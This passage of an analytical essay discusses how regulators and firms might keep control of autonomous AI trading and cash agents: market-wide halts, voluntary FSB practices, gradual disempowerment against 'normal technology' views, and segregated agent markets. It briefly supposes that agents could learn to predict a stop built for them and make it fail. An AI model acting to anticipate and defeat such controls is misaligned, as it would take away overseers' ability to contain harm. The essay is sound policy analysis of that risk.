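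Approval by one firm's staff also wouldn't stop a run involving many firms. Breeden argues that regulators now have to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do. The Bank of England could use its work on simulated markets to explore a way to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Stock exchanges already have similar rules for sharp price falls, with mixed results. In March 2020, American share prices fell by 7% on four days, and exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes each time. Prices never fell far enough to trigger the next halt, at 13%. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

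The two American thresholds were much further apart, so investors had less reason to rush to sell after the first halt. This is only a plausible explanation, since the markets differed in many other ways. But if it is right, AI agents that learned to predict a stop designed for them could cause it to fail badly. A stop that applied only to agents would also require exchanges to know which orders came from them, and would remove any agents still willing to buy.

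Breeden also asks whether agents could have public policy objectives built into their goals. The withdrawal game with two companies shows how much this might help. An agent that cares only about its own company holds if it is at least 80% sure that the other will hold. If it gave the other company's money a tenth as much weight as its own company's, it would hold if it were more than 65% sure, and with half as much weight, more than 27% sure. But if the other agent withdraws anyway, the company whose agent holds gets £60 instead of £80, so a treasurer would have little reason to buy such an agent unless every other investor had to use one too.

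Most of these proposals are not binding rules.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| The FSB's 12 practices, including approval triggers for agents | Final since October 2026, but voluntary |
| A market-wide stop for faulty AI trading | An idea that Breeden said in June 2026 research could explore |
| Public policy objectives in agents' goals | An idea that Breeden said in June 2026 research could explore |
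| UK rules on payments made by AI agents | In June 2026 the government intended to consult on them |
| The ability to cancel all of a trading algorithm's open orders at once | Required in the EU since 2018, and the UK kept the rule when it left |
| Halts in share trading after large falls | In force on American exchanges, among others |

Voluntary practices can still influence firms, because supervisors may use them when judging whether a firm has met its existing duties. The industry seems aware of this. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association asked the FSB to keep its approach based on principles and not to let the practices become prescriptive (GFMA 2026). This would let each firm fit its limits to what its agents do. But each firm could then choose limits that protect itself, and ten companies that do this can together empty a fund in two days, even if each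 company's limits are sensible.

### Losing control without a failure

The formula for stopping assumes there is a failure to prevent, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy even if every AI system worked as its owner intended.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well. They think this is partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore them for long. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions will need people less and will have less reason to serve them. People's loss of influence in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers may still have money to spend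 on influencing laws and public opinion.

The cash agent could contribute to this without making a mistake. The company stops training people to manage cash because the agent does it better. Other companies follow, since anyone who keeps a large treasury department has higher costs. Funds begin to write their notices for agents, which makes them harder for people to read. The treasurer still has the right to overrule the agent, but no longer knows enough to tell when to do so. A forecaster could correctly predict the agent's choice every day and still not notice that the treasurer was losing influence.

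Kulveit and colleagues could reply that even if people still owned the companies and elected the governments, ownership and voting would depend on institutions that continued to respect them. Many political scientists think that governments funded by oil are less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from companies run by AI might change in the same way. This isn't inevitable, since some oil-rich countries, such as Norway, are well-functioning democracies.

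Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to keep control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, and argue that people can prevent a capable system from becoming powerful. They point out many options between trusting a system completely and approving its every action. Firms can audit and monitor systems, restrict their permissions and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers have long done with other dangerous technology.

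Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on how AI spreads. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They argue that businesses would have their own reasons to control AI systems, because poorly controlled ones would make too many errors to be worth using. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

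Recent evidence on finance largely fits this account. Only 2% of the firms in the Bank of England and FCA's October survey gave any agent broad autonomy. JPMorganChase told the FSB that its practices for governing agents include restricted permissions, circuit breakers, human override and limits beyond which an agent must refer a decision upwards. This is the bank's own description and does not show whether the controls work, but it suggests that a large firm can see commercial reasons to restrict its agents even when no binding rule requires it.

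Kulveit and colleagues can reply convincingly that a good record makes people depend on a system. After three calm years, the company would give the cash agent more authority and drop its own reserve, though it would have learned little about what the agent does in a crisis. A firm's self-interest also doesn't protect outsiders from harm that the firm doesn't pay for. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that regulation exists for such cases, and they take seriously gradual harms such as the concentration of power. But regulators may need to act sooner than they are used to. Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, such as research, but warns that this could change quickly.

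The disagreement is partly about whether companies will pay to be able to operate without AI if their competitors don't. A regulator could gather evidence by asking firms to run an important function without its AI system for one day each year and report the cost. If the cost stayed low as firms used more AI, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If it rose every year, or firms refused to try because the risk was too great, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' view.

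### Separate markets for agents

Another way to limit dependence is to keep agents' dealings with one another partly separate from the rest of the economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify markets of AI agents by whether somebody designed them or they grew on their own, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. They think the world is heading towards a large agent economy that nobody has designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They would prefer people to design such markets deliberately, and discuss using auctions to share out resources fairly.

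Suppose the cash agents trade with one another in credits, which companies can exchange for pounds, but only up to £1 million a day in total. If faulty agents drive the value of the credits up or down, the exchange limit slows the effect on the companies' bank accounts, giving people time to close the market. Like a daily cap on one company's agent, this limit on the whole market works without anyone predicting what the agents will do.

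The barrier works only while people outside the market don't rely on what is inside it. Suppose a bank accepts £20 million of credits as security for loans. If the credits become worthless and the borrowers can't repay, the bank can lose £20 million, even if the exchange never converted more than £1 million in a day. If the company is relying on its credits to pay Friday's wages, closing the market also delays the wages. The designers would therefore have to restrict borrowing against the credits as well as exchanging them. But if the company couldn't borrow against its credits or use them to pay wages, it would find the market less useful, and its treasurer would have a reason to look for one with fewer restrictions.
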